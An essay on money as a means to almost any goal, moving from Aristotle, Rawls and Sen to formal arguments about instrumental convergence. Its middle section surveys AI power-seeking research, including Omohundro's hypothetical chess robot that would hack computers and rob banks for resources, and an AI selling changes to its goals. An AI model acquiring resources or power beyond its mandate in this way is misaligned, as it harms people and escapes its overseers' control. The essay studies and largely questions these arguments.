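# Money as a means to almost any goal, and where it fails

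## What it means to call money a useful means to almost any goal

Money is whatever people in a society generally accept in exchange for goods, services and labour. Money can buy so many things that people with very different aims nearly all have some use for it. Suppose a woman wants to finish a dictionary of the dialect her grandparents spoke, her neighbour wants to bring his brother over from another country, and someone else cares mostly about winning the local sailing race. None of them needs to care about being rich, but $10,000 would help all three. It would buy the dictionary-maker a few months away from her job, cover the brother's visa and air fare, and put new sails on the boat.

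The dictionary, the reunion and the race are final goals (also called terminal goals), which a person wants for their own sake. The $10,000 is an instrumental goal, wanted because it helps to reach another goal. The difference shows when the means stops serving the end. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes a donor who gives to an organisation so that poor people will live better. If the donor found out that the money did them no good, the donations would stop.

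Many instrumental goals serve only one purpose. Getting new sails, for example, doesn't help anyone write a dictionary. A convergent instrumental goal is one that serves a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. This definition follows Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which he wrote about artificial agents, as Stephen Omohundro had before him. The range of situations matters as well as the range of goals, because a castaway with a suitcase of banknotes may have the same goals as anyone else but can't buy anything.

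Money differs from other valuable things partly in its liquidity, which is how quickly, and with how little loss, an owner can exchange a resource for something else. If the dictionary-maker inherited a $10,000 piano instead of the cash, she would have to find a buyer, and if she needed the money by Friday, she might have to take $6,000. Conversion, or turning money into something a person ultimately wants, such as safety or company, can still fail after the sale has gone through. The dictionary-maker may take months off work and write no entries, and someone who buys new sails may still lose the race.

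### Three claims about money

When people call money important, they may mean any of the following:

- More money would help with most goals.
- Getting more money is worth what it costs.
- Money is worth wanting for itself.

The claim that having money helps and the claim that earning it helps need different evidence. The cleanest test of the first is to give someone $10,000, change nothing else, and see whether she gets closer to her goal. But most people have to give something up to get money. If a dictionary-maker can earn the $10,000 only by working evenings for a year, and evenings are when she writes her entries, her opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative she gives up) is a year of work on the dictionary. Earning the money might well set her back, even though having it would help. A study that found lottery winners closer to their goals would support the claim that having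 money helps. It would be of very little use to someone choosing between careers, because a lottery winner gives up only the price of a ticket.

Turning down a chance to earn money also doesn't show that money is useless to a person. A surgeon who declines extra shifts shows only that she had a better use for the time.

Money is worth earning, but that doesn't make it worth wanting for itself. Someone who works overtime to buy sails for a boat has a reason to stop once the boat has them. A person who wanted a bank balance they could never spend, give away, borrow against or show to anybody would want money as a final goal. That would be a fact about the person's psychology, and it wouldn't settle whether anyone has good reason to want such a balance.

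### Aristotle, Schopenhauer and Rawls

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle rejects the idea that money is worth wanting for itself. In Book I he looks for the chief good, the thing for whose sake people do everything else, and in chapter 5 he considers whether it might be found in a life of enjoyment, politics or contemplation. He gives the life of money-making one sentence, in which he says that people take it up under compulsion and that wealth cannot be the good he is looking for because it is "merely useful and for the sake of something else".

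Chapter 7 gives the reasoning behind this. Aristotle sorts ends by how final they are. People choose wealth, flutes and other instruments for the sake of something else. They would choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue even if nothing came of them, but they also choose them for the sake of happiness. They never choose happiness for the sake of anything else. Asking whether people would choose something even if nothing came of it is close to the frozen bank balance test above, and Aristotle evidently thought wealth would fail. He says people get this wrong because they identify happiness with whatever they lack, so the same man will say it is health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor.

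The comparison with flutes shows how narrow the point is. A flute is good for one thing. Aristotle's remark places money among the tools without explaining why someone with no interest in music would want this particular tool, and he does not treat wealth as reliably beneficial either, since he mentions in passing that it has ruined people. (His *Politics*, which deals with acquisition that has no limit, raises a different worry.)

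People are often reproached for loving money above everything. In *The Wisdom of Life*, the nineteenth-century philosopher Schopenhauer called this love natural, because money can turn into whatever one wants next, like Proteus, the Greek sea god who changed his shape at will. Food is good only for the hungry, drugs only for the sick, and fur only in winter. "Everything else can satisfy only one wish, one need", he wrote, whereas money satisfies all of them in the abstract.

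Schopenhauer's argument is nearly the modern form of the convergence claim, and it explains well why money differs from a flute. But he goes too far in calling money alone "absolutely good". His examples show that money can satisfy more wishes than fur can. Its value still depends on someone having a wish and on somebody being willing to sell what would satisfy it. A person with no wishes left would have no use for money.

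Schopenhauer himself describes a goal that money makes harder to reach. In the same chapter, he argues that it is better to start a political career without a penny. Advancement, he says, depends on the favour of powerful people, who like to feel superior, and only a pauper can keep bowing low enough to please them. A man born to an independent fortune holds his head up and makes himself unwelcome. Schopenhauer's tone is sour, and he offers only his own observation as evidence. If he is right, though, politics is a counterexample to the claim that money helps with every goal, while the claim that it helps with almost any goal allows for some exceptions of this kind.

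In the twentieth century, the American political philosopher John Rawls built the idea into a theory of justice. He held that a society should arrange its inequalities to the greatest benefit of its least advantaged members. To identify those members, he compared people's shares of primary goods rather than their happiness. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes primary goods as things "a rational man wants whatever else he wants". The broad categories are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and he also includes a sense of one's own worth. Rawls assumes that people with more of these goods will generally be more successful in carrying out their plans, whatever those plans are. *Original Position*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes income and wealth among the "all-purpose means" in its summary of his theory.

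Rawls thus relies on the convergence claim, because comparing incomes would be a poor guide to who is badly off if money did not help people with most of their plans. He does little to prove the claim, though. He "supposes" and "assumes" it, and says it seems evident that income and wealth fit the description. His list also includes liberties and opportunities, and he never suggests that a large enough income would make up for having no rights.

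In *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, on Econlib, Rawls's critic Anthony de Jasay argues that if primary goods are only means to a life plan, a person needs enough of them to carry out the plan and has no reason to want more. Yet Rawls's rule requires society to maximise the share of the worst off, not merely to make it adequate. De Jasay concludes that Rawls must be treating the goods as ends as well as means. The objection has some force for goals with a fixed price, since another $10,000 is no help in bringing the brother once he has arrived. It is weaker for goals with no natural stopping point. A dictionary can always have more entries, so its maker can want more money for it indefinitely without wanting money for its own sake.

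### Equal incomes, unequal results

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a more damaging objection to using income as the measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) retells an example from his lectures "Equality of What?". Two people have the same resources, but one has a disability. She must spend a considerable part of hers on a wheelchair just to move around, so she has less left for anything else she wants to do. Even with the wheelchair, she can only go to places that are wheelchair accessible.

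Sen calls the differences between these two people conversion factors. These are personal or social circumstances, including the built surroundings, that affect how much good a given sum does someone. Some of the factors here lie in the woman's body, some in public policy and how people treat her, and some in steps, kerbs and buses. She could do more with the same income in a city that had ramps.

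*Disability Price Tag 2025* (2025), by the British disability charity Scope, estimates from household survey data that disabled households in the UK need an extra £1,095 a month on average to reach the same standard of living as other households. By that average, a disabled household would need £4,095 a month to live as well as its neighbours do on £3,000. The state benefit meant to help with these costs averages £465 a month across households, which leaves a gap of £630.

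*Estimating the magnitude and scope of disability-related direct costs* (Banks, Morris and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 studies covering 67 countries and found that the extra costs were substantial and often raised the risk of poverty significantly. The estimates varied a great deal with the method, the setting and the person, so £1,095 should not be treated as a universal figure. Most of the methods probably underestimate the costs. Three of the four that researchers use rely on actual spending or living standards and miss unmet needs, so a person who needs a wheelchair but cannot afford one may appear to have no wheelchair costs. Banks and colleagues add that most official poverty assessments assume that people with and without disabilities need to consume the same amount, which hides the problem Sen described. Some needs are also beyond any one family's budget. Parents can pay for tutoring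 and adapted materials, but part of what a disabled child needs depends on public investment in inclusive schools.

Disability can also make money harder to get. Writing about India, Mahal (2024) uses Sen's terms to distinguish this "earnings handicap" from a "conversion handicap", which reduces what a person can do with a given sum. The two handicaps correspond to two of the claims above.

People who convert money badly may still gain as much as others, or more, from having more of it, because the good a whole income does differs from its marginal value, the good done by one more pound. The woman with the wheelchair gets less out of her income than her counterpart does, so her next hundred pounds may go on something more urgent. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point in *freer than others*, his review of Sen in the London Review of Books: the same addition does different amounts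 of good to different people, and to one person in different contexts, and a hundred pounds means more to someone who has little.

This is compatible with the claim that more money would help with most goals, since both people in Sen's example are better off with more. But the same sum can help some people more than others, so evidence about what it did for one group may be a poor guide to what it would do for another.

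### A popular modern statement

Outside academic philosophy, the case for money tends to come as advice. In *Things I Wish They'd Taught Me When I Was Younger*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, Chris Hallquist explains "why money is awesome" to a younger self who had not seen it. Hallquist's father had recommended a high-paying career, but he seemed to spend his own money on boats and family vacations, which were nice but did not seem worth planning a working life around. Hallquist came to think that this was far too small a sample of what money can get. The range is enormous, and the dull, obvious examples matter more than the exotic ones.

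Hallquist's post draws one argument from the saying that there are some things money can't buy. Nobody bothers to say this about bartering hand-knit scarves, and the saying is worth repeating only because money buys so much that the exceptions stand out. This argument is neat but rather slight, since a proverb is evidence about what people find surprising, and people could be wrong about how many exceptions there are. The rest of the post has more substance. Hallquist argues that money is often the better way to get even those things a person could get without it (a well-paid lawyer can hire a cleaner), and that it tends to make things that are not literally for sale, including happiness, easier to acquire.

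The readers who objected mostly questioned whether money is worth the work of earning it, and they could be right about that without money being any less useful to have. One thought that forty hours a week was a huge commitment and doubted that the hours money buys back could make up for the hours wasted on work. Another knew many people who had left stressful, high-paying jobs for calmer ones and now enjoyed cleaning their own houses. A third pointed out that in most jobs it is hard to work a little more for a little more pay. A graduate student came closer to denying that more money would help, saying that most of a $350,000 salary would end up going to charity, but giving to charity is also a goal that the salary would serve.

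Hallquist had conceded much of the point about cost. The post recommends finding out what one could earn, to know what one gives up by doing something else, but it does not tell everyone to choose a career for the pay alone. Hallquist also does not suggest wanting money for its own sake. One option in the post is to take a high-paying job one hates, work hard while young and retire early, which makes sense only for someone who intends to trade the money back for time.

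## The argument that more money helps almost any goal

Rawls assumed that income helps people carry out their plans, whatever those plans are, but did little to prove it. Economists can prove part of this claim in a few steps by comparing what a person can afford before and after she gets more money.

### The budget set

Suppose n goods are for sale at prices p = (p₁, …, pₙ). A bundle x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists how much of each good someone buys. It costs p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ, or p·x for short. A woman with m dollars can choose any bundle for which p·x ≤ m, and economists call these bundles her budget set.

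If she has a larger sum, m′, and prices stay the same, she can still afford every bundle she could before, since anything that cost at most m also costs at most m′. She can also afford some bundles that used to be too expensive. Let u(x) be a score for how well bundle x serves her goal, and let V(m) be the best score she can reach with m dollars. The bundle that gave her V(m) is still available, so V(m′) ≥ V(m), which means more money cannot make her best attainable outcome worse.

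The proof works whatever her goal is, but it depends on prices not changing. If everyone in a town received $10,000 and landlords raised rents to match, tenants might be no better off. V is also only the best score she could reach, and she might fall short of it by spending the money badly.

The argument also assumes that money she has no use for does her no harm. Economists call this condition free disposal. It is easy to miss because it is expressed by the ≤ sign, which lets her spend less than she has. If she had to spend exactly m′, she could not choose any bundle that cost less, and the first step of the proof would fail.

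This also works with smaller sums. The dictionary-maker pays a student $25 an hour to transcribe recordings, and each hour yields two entries. Her neighbour needs $1,800 for his brother's visa and flight. A third person swims for free every morning in the lake at the end of his road, and wants only to keep doing it.

| Money available | Dictionary entries | Brother arrives? | Swims in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
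| $1,000 | 80 | no | 365 |
| $2,000 | 160 | yes | 365 |
| $3,000 | 240 | yes | 365 |

Every extra thousand helps the dictionary-maker. For her neighbour's goal concerning his brother, the second thousand helps a great deal and the third does not help at all. No amount helps the swimmer. The proof shows only that extra money never leaves any of them worse off.

To get from "more money never hurts" to "more money helps with almost any goal", we have to assume that, for most of the goals people have, someone is selling something that would help. This is an empirical claim that seems true of most modern societies, but no theorem guarantees it. If a government handed out travel permits by rank and banned their sale, every entry in the neighbour's column might be "no".

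### Chess robots and paperclips

Much of the recent work on this argument concerns artificial agents, which may not want food, comfort or company. If resources would help even a machine with a very strange goal, their usefulness can't depend on human tastes.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a tendency to acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

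Money is missing from that list, but it appears in a later example. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot would try to get computing power, which it needs to play, and money, which it could use to buy chess books and hire tutors. Since nothing in its goal counts against crime, it would be willing to break into computers and rob banks. It would want these resources early so that it could use them for longer. It would also divide each resource so that an extra unit helped equally in every use. For example, another dollar spent on tutors would help its chess as much as another dollar spent on books.

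He adds that a system that became very poor might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products. Similarly, a dictionary-maker might compromise her goal a little by including a sponsor's brand names in exchange for money to fund the rest of her work.

Unlike Omohundro's basic resources, money is useful only where someone will accept it. On an empty planet, energy could still run a machine, but money would be as useless as the castaway's banknotes. The case for money as a convergent instrumental goal is therefore a bit weaker than the case for energy or matter, and it applies in fewer situations.

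Bostrom agrees with Omohundro about resources but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests a felt urge. Filing a tax return helps people with most of their goals because it keeps them out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say that a typical person has a drive to file one. He also notes that people usually seek far more resources than they need to survive. Some of the extra goes on comfort and convenience. He thinks much of it serves social ends such as status, friends and influence, and that a smaller number of people want it for altruistic projects or expensive private ones.

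He also comes close to answering de Jasay, who held that a person with a fixed plan needs only enough to carry it out. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Likewise, the neighbour could pay a lawyer to check his brother's visa, and then pay another to check the first one's work. Each further check is worth much less than the last, so the example works only if the agent has no better use for its resources. The neighbour almost certainly has better uses for his, and he would probably hire at most one lawyer.

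Both writers assume an agent that is good at choosing what serves its goals. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro defends this assumption by arguing that inconsistent agents lose resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, spending time and energy only to return to where she started. Rivals could also exploit the inconsistency to take her money, so competition pushes agents towards consistency. Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, has little to lose from a few inconsistent beliefs.

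### A model of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model that divides the world into regions. At each step the agent splits its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has sent there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. It can always do nothing in a region, which needs no resources. The agent's goal scores the final state of each region, and the agent follows the plan with the highest total score.

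In this model resources are "never detrimental", because they only add to the actions the agent can take. They have positive value if the best plan the agent could follow includes an action it can't take without them. This matches the result from the budget set. The dictionary-maker's best plan includes hours of transcription that she has to pay for, so money has positive value for her. The swimmer's best plan doesn't include anything that requires money.

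Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove theorems about when an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about. As a household example, suppose the dictionary-maker has an attic full of old furniture and doesn't mind what happens to it. Hiring a van costs $100, and a dealer will pay $600 for the furniture. They call a plan that pays for itself in this way a "cheap lunch".

If she doesn't need the $100 for anything else in the meantime, at least one of her best plans includes selling the furniture, since selling can't hurt. If the $500 profit would let her do better on the dictionary than she ever could otherwise, all her best plans include selling. The last theorem drops the assumption that she is indifferent to the attic. Even if she is fond of the furniture, she will sell it if the gain to the dictionary matters more to her than the state of the attic ever could.

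Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and a bit can be 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent's goal is to maximize a weighted count of 1s, in which some regions count more than others and one region doesn't count at all. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the other regions have at least as many 0s as the region that doesn't count has bits, the agent burns every bit in that region, or all but one. The number of 0s matters because energy is useful to this agent only while it has 0s left to turn into 1s.

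The theorems are easy to prove, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that they will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They also point out that an agent would have to be nearly omniscient to find the best plan every time, and no real buyer is. The model also assumes free disposal, meaning that resources the agent leaves unused have no effect on anything. The agent's score depends on the final state of each region and never on what the agent owns. These assumptions are part of the reason that extra resources are "never detrimental" in the model.

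### An agent with random goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that does not depend on regions or any other detail of the agent's surroundings. He asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about what it wanted.

Tarsney starts with a decision tree, a diagram of the choices an agent may face and the chance events between them. The tree ends in a finite number of possible outcomes, at least three. Once the agent chooses a strategy for the whole tree, each outcome has a definite probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. At each position in the tree, the agent can therefore choose from a set of lotteries, which serves the same purpose as the budget set. An agent with a larger set has more power, meaning a greater ability to influence what happens.

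Next he gives the agent a randomly generated utility function. In other words, chance decides how much the agent values each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The random draw has to meet three conditions:

- It favours no outcome in advance, so swapping the values of two outcomes gives an equally likely result.
- It rules out no pattern of values.
- The chance of an agent that values every outcome equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals to speak of.

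The agent then picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It breaks ties at random.

Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some others. Tarsney calls this relation inclusion, and he proves that the random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. The reasoning is much like that for the budget set. The agent's favorite lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the larger set can't be worse, and one of the extra lotteries might be better.

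Suppose the smaller set lets the agent have tea or coffee, and the larger set adds cocoa. If the agent never likes two drinks equally, and each drink is equally likely to be its favourite, cocoa is its favourite one time in three, and it then has to choose the larger set. Otherwise, it can get its favourite from either set and tosses a coin. It therefore chooses the larger set with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

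Tarsney gets a stronger result when the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. The agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set becomes better if a small amount of probability moves from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. If the amount is small enough, the new lottery is in the larger set. The random agent therefore chooses the larger set with probability 1.

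Suppose a machine serves tea, coffee or cocoa, each with probability one third. A second machine is the same except for a dial that lets the user shift up to ten percentage points of probability from any drink to any other. Anyone who prefers one drink to another does better with the second machine.

Tarsney names money, along with energy and computing power, as an example of something that might widen an agent's options in every direction. He thinks the proofs cover survival and information fairly well, but he calls the connection with resources "a bit more tenuous", because it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that generic resources help with every goal.

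Money does not widen an agent's options in every direction, because it cannot raise the chance of every outcome. No sum of money makes a fair coin more likely to land heads, so someone who cared only about the coin would gain nothing from being rich. The weaker claim that money adds options and removes none is easier to defend, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose more money when doing so requires no sacrifice.

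Even that claim rarely applies to real decisions because, as Tarsney admits, most choices close off some possibilities as they open others, so one position seldom includes everything the other offers. He therefore tries a looser measure based only on the size of a set of outcomes, not on which outcomes it contains. A choice between tea and coffee then gives as much power as a choice between coffee and cocoa. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, but the two may be equally likely unless the larger set extends further in every direction.

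No measure of this kind can rank every pair of options, though. For example, a ministry might let a civil servant influence which of four towns it sends her to. She can either veto one town, which leaves the other three equally likely, or name one town, which gives it a 1/2 chance and each of the others a 1/6 chance.

If she would be happy anywhere except one awful town, she should use the veto, which guarantees a good result, while naming a town gives her only a 5/6 chance. If she could be happy in only one of the four towns, she should name it, which gives her a 1/2 chance instead of the veto's 1/3. Someone who knows nothing about her tastes can't say whether she is more likely to use the veto or name a town. Tarsney's proof uses this pair of options for any case with three or more outcomes. It shows that any ranking of all options by power will sometimes fail to predict which of two options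 an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

Two sums of money are easy to rank, because $2,000 buys everything that $1,000 buys. Two job offers may be harder to rank, because a job that pays more but takes up the evenings opens some options and closes others. Reasoning about power in the abstract won't settle which offer is better.

Tarsney expects his results to be most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nobody today can hope for that, and he notes that people who pursue power may have to give up a quiet private life.

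### When unwanted money does harm

The loss of a quiet life is also a problem for the budget-set argument. Suppose the swimmer wins $2 million and the local paper prints his name. He has no use for the money, so he leaves it in the bank. According to the argument, his situation has not changed. But his cousins start asking for loans, a man he met once proposes a business, and he begins to worry about burglars. Some mornings he deals with all this instead of swimming, and his total for the year drops from 365 swims to, say, 340.

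Giving the money away may not fix this, because the requests and threats come from people who believe he is rich, and some of them, such as burglars, may not know that he no longer is. If he could have collected the prize anonymously, free disposal would have held and he would have lost nothing. His score now depends on how much money he has as well as on what he buys, so it is u(x, m) instead of u(x). Buying the same things with more money in the bank no longer gives him the same outcome, so V(m′) may be less than V(m).

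In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes two milder drawbacks of having more options. He points out that choosing takes longer, and that it isn't irrational to prefer a short list drawn up by someone else. He adds that people with fewer options may resent those with more, which can damage relationships.

The burden of choosing seems a weak objection for money, since someone who gets a pay rise can keep buying what she bought last year with little thought. Other people's resentment is harder to avoid because it depends on what they know and feel. Gallow offers both as possibilities and does not estimate how often they would outweigh the benefits.

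A person's goal may also forbid owning money. Suppose a friar who has vowed to own nothing inherits $50,000. If he can refuse it, he is no worse off. But if the law makes him the owner before he hears of it, and his vow rules out owning anything even for a day, his goal has already failed, and giving the money away the next morning won't change that. The money could still help with his other goals if someone else owned it. If he also wants to feed the poor of his parish, for example, $50,000 left directly to the parish kitchen would serve that goal very well.

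Official rules can have a similar effect. If a benefit stops once a claimant's savings pass a limit, receiving a small gift may leave her poorer. Giving the money away may not bring her back under the limit, because some rules still count it.

Gallow takes the idea behind the friar's case much further. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who has randomly drawn desires and can care about which choice she made as well as its results. For Sia, taking money and never touching it is a different outcome from never having taken it. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Random desires of this sort therefore create no general bias towards acquiring resources.

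Agents with randomly chosen goals lean towards choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose someone offers Sia five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a four-in-five chance that she will turn down the first and wait. Keeping cash instead of spending it is a bit like waiting.

Gallow warns against reading this as a tendency to seek resources or safety, and uses a game of Russian roulette to show why. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Because pulling the trigger can lead to more choices, she is likely to pull it if her desires are random.

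Tarsney and Gallow reach different results largely because Tarsney allows an agent to reach the same outcome with or without the extra power, while Gallow treats these as different outcomes that the agent may value differently. For people and money, Tarsney's assumption seems closer to the truth most of the time. Few people would mind having an extra $1,000 in the bank while doing what they would have done anyway. The friar is an exception, and so is the swimmer if his neighbours find out about the money.

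### Is the claim trivial?

Gallow also points out that some definitions of "power" would make the thesis trivially true. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then of course it is useful. But cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in that sense too, and that is no reason to think superintelligent robots will carry candles or dance.

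Tarsney quotes this objection and grants that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but he gives two reasons to care about them. First, they help show when agents would accept risk to gain more options. Any agent with a preference between outcomes will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get a set of options that is larger in every direction, but only some agents will do so for a set that merely includes the smaller one. Second, the same short proofs cover several instrumental goals, such as survival and information, that people had argued for one at a time. He also notes that Gallow's definition ties power to the agent's own ends, whereas Tarsney's measures do not.

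The budget-set argument also applies to a free box of birthday candles. The box can't make anyone's best attainable outcome worse, as long as they can leave it in a drawer. Money differs from candles because it benefits far more people. The candles help someone who has a cake, but almost everyone else could at best sell them for a dollar or two.

So Gallow is right that it is unexciting to claim free money can't hurt. But his objection doesn't apply to the claim that money improves the outcome for most goals. Whether that is true depends on what people want and what others will sell them.

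### Useful to have, and likely to be pursued

In his convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish.

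He uses money as an example. It would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and while he might compromise on these now and then, he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain.

Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank and Thorstad would not, although money would be useful to both. The robot's only goal gives it no reason to avoid robbery, whereas Thorstad has to weigh the money against the damage that robbery would do to his other goals.

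A robbery also differs from the windfall in the budget-set argument because it removes an option. If Thorstad got away with it, he could still buy everything he could buy before, but he could no longer be someone who had never robbed a bank.

Gallow also distinguishes between having wealth and trying to get it. He says being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might well fail. In another example, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

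Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at so little cost that it would pursue them anyway. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already assuming something about what the agent wants.

Having a reason to pursue an instrumental goal is a step between the goal being useful and someone actually pursuing it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, works from the widely accepted view that a person has an instrumental reason to do something if, and only if, it promotes one of her goals. If she wants to stay dry, she has a reason to put up her umbrella, unless it is full of holes.

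Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Everybody would have a reason to press it, whatever their goals were. Money is a weak version of this button, since it helps only with goals that something for sale can serve. But a stronger reason to do something else may outweigh a reason to get money. Sharadin also argues that the main philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal don't support the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

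Thorstad raises a further doubt about theorems that count possible goals, focusing on one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They show that under most ways of shuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes, keeping options open is at least as good as closing them off. Thorstad replies that we can learn little about how an actual agent will behave from the number of possible shufflings. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it is not plausible that he could easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more shufflings that favour crime, but it makes him hardly any more likely to commit a crime.

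This doubt applies to some extent to Tarsney's random agent, and Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. The doubt weakens the case for money much less when applied to people. A random agent represents complete ignorance about what someone wants, and we know more than that about people. Most of them want things like housing, food, travel and time off work, and they can see that these cost money.

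How far someone will go to get money is also a separate matter. Thorstad says that most of us pursue money some of the time, but that far fewer would do others serious harm to get it, and very few want to rule the world.

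## How ready money protects against needs no one foresaw

The budget-set argument applied to a buyer who knows what she wants, but people often have to decide what to own before they know what they will need. If the dictionary-maker spends a spare $1,000 today on forty hours of transcription and her roof starts leaking next month, the transcripts won't help, whereas she could have used the money to pay a roofer. She wouldn't have needed to predict the leak to benefit from keeping the money, because roofers, dentists and airlines all accept it.

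### The most saleable good

The Austrian economist Menger built a theory of money on this difference between money and other goods in his 1892 article *On the Origins of Money*. He started from the fact that the price at which a person can buy a good whenever she likes is higher than the price at which she can sell it. A shop, for example, won't buy back a coat the same afternoon for what it charged. The gap varies widely between goods. In his examples, a merchant who had to sell corn at once in an organised market lost at most a few pence on the total, while a merchant with a large stock of silk lost a considerable percentage. Someone who had to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts did far worse.

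His term "saleability" essentially means liquidity. A good's saleability depends on how many people want it and what they can afford, whether the owner can divide it, how cheaply she can move and store it, and what limits law or custom puts on selling it. The inherited piano from the start of this account does badly on most of these counts because few people want one, it can't be divided, and moving it takes a van.

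Saleability also explains why people accept money they have no direct use for. Suppose a baker wants shoes, the cobbler wants firewood and the woodcutter wants bread, so no two of them can swap directly. The baker can still trade her bread for firewood she doesn't need, then trade the firewood for shoes. Menger thought money arose from many trades like this one, without anyone planning it. Traders exchanged their goods for more saleable ones, others copied the traders who did well, and eventually nearly everyone accepted the same few goods, which made those goods more saleable still. Many anthropologists doubt this history, because they have found little sign of societies that ran on barter before they had money. The observation about selling prices holds even if this history is wrong.

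Menger says the owner of money has "assured control over every commodity to be had on the market", whenever she likes and usually at the going price. He contrasts her with the owner of a stock of surgical instruments who must pay his creditors now. That owner must first find a buyer, and the price he gets depends largely on luck. People notice forced sales because the seller usually loses money, but they hardly notice the forced purchases they make every day, since someone who must have bread tonight pays the same price as everybody else.

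Here is how five common resources compare on liquidity, from most to least:

- **Cash** pays a bill today at its full value.
- **Shares** in a large company sell in seconds while the market is open, and the money usually arrives within days. The price may be well below what the owner paid.
- **A house** often takes months to sell, and fees take part of the price. The owner can't sell just the bathroom to pay a dentist, although a bank may lend against the whole house.
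- **A degree** has no legitimate buyer. Its holder can turn it into money only by finding a job and doing the work.
- **A favour owed** is good with one person, who may have moved away or may remember the debt differently. A dentist won't accept it.

This ranking reflects how easily each thing can be exchanged for something else, not how valuable it is. A degree may bring in far more over a lifetime than its holder could have saved in cash, and a friend who owes a favour may arrive sooner than any tradesman if the trouble is something he can fix. The favour comes last because it is the hardest to exchange.

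### Cash against a specialised asset

Suppose a farmer expects either a flood or a drought next year and can buy a pump now or keep the money. In a flood, the pump would be worth 100 to him. In a drought, he would have to sell it for only 20 to someone who didn't need one either. The cash would be worth 80 in both cases. It would be worth less than the pump in a flood because pumps cost more once the water is rising.

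| | Flood | Drought | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Cash | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The pump is worth 100 to him in a flood and 20 in a drought, while the cash is worth 80 in either case. If flood and drought are equally likely, the pump is worth 60 on average, so he does better to keep the cash. If he is certain of a flood, he should buy the pump. In general, if p is the probability of a flood, the pump is worth 100p + 20(1 − p) on average, or 20 + 80p. This equals 80 when p is 0.75, so the pump is the better choice only if he thinks a flood is more than three times as likely as a drought.

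Averages don't show how bad the worst case is. At p = 0.75 the two choices have the same average, but with the pump he has a one-in-four chance of ending up with 20. If 20 is too little to keep the farm going, he has good reason to hold cash even when the chance of a flood is somewhat above 0.75.

Knowing more about the future makes cash less useful. If the farmer knew for certain what was coming, he would buy the pump before a flood and keep his cash before a drought. If the two were equally likely, he would end up with 90 on average, 10 more than if he always kept cash. Insurance could also beat cash against a rare and expensive loss, because a small premium may buy a large payout. But insurance covers only the events named in the policy, while cash also helps with events nobody thought to name.

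The same arithmetic applies when people are unsure of their own goals. Suppose the dictionary-maker could turn her spare room into a recording studio, which would be worth 100 to her if she still cared about the dictionary in five years and 20 if she had left it to open a school. If she can't tell which is more likely, she should keep the money. Ready money is therefore worth most to people who don't know what they will need or want. A nineteen-year-old with no settled plans has more use for it than a violin maker who has wanted the same workshop for thirty years and knows which tools to buy.

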